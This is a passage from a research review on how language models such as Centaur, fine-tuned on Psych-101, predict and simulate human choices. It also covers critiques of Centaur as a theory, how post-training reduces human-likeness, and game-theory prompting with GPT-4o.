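A much smaller model can match Centaur on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when they added enough parameters to it. Among eight models that they could compare fairly, the best and worst differed by 0.028 nats on new participants in familiar experiments, which means the best assigned about 3% more probability to people's responses.

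They also tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced this larger dataset, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On these new experiments, the same eight models differed by 0.244 nats, or about 28% in probability, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

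All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones. This is partly because the best untrained model had 14 billion parameters and most of the others were far smaller. Still, training on 160 experiments did not make a small model good at predicting human behaviour in general.

More recordings of the same kind would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data for their largest model, its score on familiar experiments improved by less, from 0.016 nats at the first doubling to 0.008 at the fourth. They suspect that adding new kinds of experiment would help more, but they did not measure this because every sample included all 160 experiments.

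A model designed for a specific task can still predict people's choices better than Centaur when Centaur has not been trained on that task. Namazova and colleagues found this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out the rule from feedback. The rule then changes without warning.

### Predicting one choice or a whole session

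In the tests above, the model predicted each choice from a record of the participant's actual earlier choices. Researchers who want simulated participants need the model to generate a whole session, with each of its own choices added to the input for the next. Driving models trained by behavioural cloning can compound their errors under the same conditions.

Namazova and colleagues used a bandit task to show the difference between predicting a participant's next choice and generating a whole session. One option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the probabilities swap after 50 trials. If a participant chooses the first option until trial 55 and the second from then on, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is wrong only once after the first trial. But if the same rule is used to generate the session, it never switches options.

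Centaur had similar trouble. In some simulated sessions it never changed its choice after the odds swapped, and in others it seemed to choose at random. A version of Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting single choices but adapted better to the swap. This task compared Centaur with a simulated learner, so it doesn't measure how far Centaur was from real people. The card-sorting test did have human data, and there Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

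Two studies disagree about how well Centaur reproduces human exploration in the horizon task, a bandit task that was in its training data. Participants get either one or six free choices, and people explore more when they have six. Binz and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur earned about as much as people in simulated sessions (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Binz and colleagues estimated exploration with a fitted parameter, whereas Namazova and colleagues counted how often the better option was chosen on each trial. This difference in method may explain part of the disagreement.

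### Whether simulated people can lead to real theories

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that it contains no account of how people think. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering longer lists better than shorter ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce such a pattern as easily as the real one. If so, Centaur's restrictiveness, in the sense used for prospect theory, would be close to zero. They also note that many participants originally saw pictures or worked under time limits, while Centaur received a written version that nobody had tested on people.

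*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes Centaur's generality, arguing that it does the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about somebody taking part in a study. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested how much a good fit reveals about the mind. They gave general-purpose language models retrieved information about the structure of the spaceship task, without training them on the task. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, so a good fit on that task is weak evidence that a model works the way people do.

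None of these objections makes Centaur's predictions less accurate, and a model that contains no theory may still help researchers find one. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues tested this in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), using choices between two products, each with up to five ratings of differing reliability. They started with two simple theories. Take-the-Best picks the product favoured by the most reliable rating on which the two differ, and Tallying picks the product that wins on more ratings.

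A language model designed experiments on which the two current theories disagreed, and Centaur supplied the choices in place of people. The system then rewrote whichever theory had predicted worse, and repeated the cycle 25 times. In the better of the two final theories, people check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop when one shows a large enough difference. If none does, they weigh all the ratings together.

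Jagadish and colleagues then compared the theories with human choices from ten experiments that the system had not used.

| Theory | Squared error on the share choosing each product |
|---|---|
| Tallying | 0.161 |
| Take-the-Best | 0.110 |
| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 |
| Two theories found with real people | 0.018 each |

The theories in the last row had an advantage, because the system had derived them from these same ten experiments. Given that advantage, the theories found with Centaur came surprisingly close to matching them. But the two starting theories were easy to beat, since both ignore the size of a difference in ratings.

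Jagadish and colleagues explain that Centaur's choices only had to favour the same theory as people's choices would, not match them exactly. The task suited Centaur because Psych-101 contains a simpler version with yes-or-no ratings, and because no trial depended on an earlier one. They recommend switching to real participants when the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments become less like the training data. The result comes from a single run on one kind of decision.

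### A rationality assumption that nobody wrote down

A language model can predict overly rational behaviour even though no modeller built in an assumption of rationality. Ryan Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models predicted choices that were more rational than those people make. One likely cause of this bias is the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Developers first train a base model to predict text, including text in which people make mistakes. In post-training, they adapt it to follow instructions or solve problems correctly. If 60% of people give a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle and 40% give the right one, a forecast with exactly those probabilities would have an average log loss of 0.67 nats, where lower is better. A model that gives the right answer 90% probability would have a loss of 1.42, much worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer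 50%.

Binz and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201. The base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every pair. They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Type of post-training | Average loss in fit to people (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
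| Processing images | 0.07 |

These effects are small, since even 0.2 usually counts as small. But they have grown in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

When a structured model expects too much rationality, lowering β is often enough to correct it. Binz and colleagues checked whether post-trained models had a similar problem, identifying people's most likely response correctly but giving it too high a probability. If that were the only problem, they would have identified this response at least as often as the base models did. They did so less often, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, and spreading probability more evenly across responses would not fully correct their predictions.

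The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This fits earlier findings that language models became more rational and showed fewer human-like biases as post-training became more extensive. It does not fully explain the gap, because training for images also reduced the fit, and that training does not obviously favour rational choice.

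Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur was trained further on human choices, and it improved on its base model by 0.28 on new tasks in Psych-201, about twice the average decline from reasoning training.

Binz and colleagues added details about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results, to the transcripts, but this helped the model very little. The effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. One possible reason is that the transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices, which may predict the next one better than age or nationality does.

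### Writing the theory into the instructions

A modeller can also give a language model a theory by writing it in the prompt. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) illustrates this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away. Suppose people given $20 offer between $6 and $9. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 would match them perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when the player has only $5. A model told that it is "self-interested but fair" might also match them, and it could apply the same instruction to a different sum or a different game.

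Manning and Horton's main test began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Each player gets what they ask for, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. With a bonus of 20, a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The amount people ask for therefore suggests how many steps ahead they reason.

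Researchers wrote instructions for different depths of reasoning and gave them to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They then chose the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the original game. The data determined how much weight each instruction got within the set the theory allowed.

To check whether the theory mattered, the researchers also tried instructions without one, such as to play as a historical figure, have a certain Myers-Briggs personality type or pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others. In four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the instructions based on depth of reasoning cut the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions.

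Four similar games are a narrow test, so Manning and Horton defined a collection of 883,320 new games by varying the rules. Some rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They fixed the instructions months before creating these games and registered the experiment in advance.

| Compared with | How much more probability the instructed model gave to people's actual choices |
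|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |

The cognitive hierarchy model also assumes that players reason to different depths, so that assumption alone doesn't explain why the instructed model predicted better. The language model may have supplied something the formula lacks, such as information about which options stand out to people under a given set of rules. The Nash equilibrium had predicted badly in Zhu and colleagues' matrix games, but in the new games it came closer than the cognitive hierarchy model. Many of the new games had an option that was best whatever the other player did, which may have made the equilibrium easier for people to find.

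Because the games were a random sample, the average result should hold for the whole collection, but it does not extend to other kinds of games, such as auctions or long negotiations. Each game had only about three players, too few to show reliably how well the model predicted that particular game.

The instructed model had both a theory and a mixture fitted to human choices, so comparing it with plain GPT-4o does not separate the effects of the two. None of the three benchmarks was a language model fine-tuned on behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether written theory would predict behaviour in new games better than fine-tuning like Centaur's.
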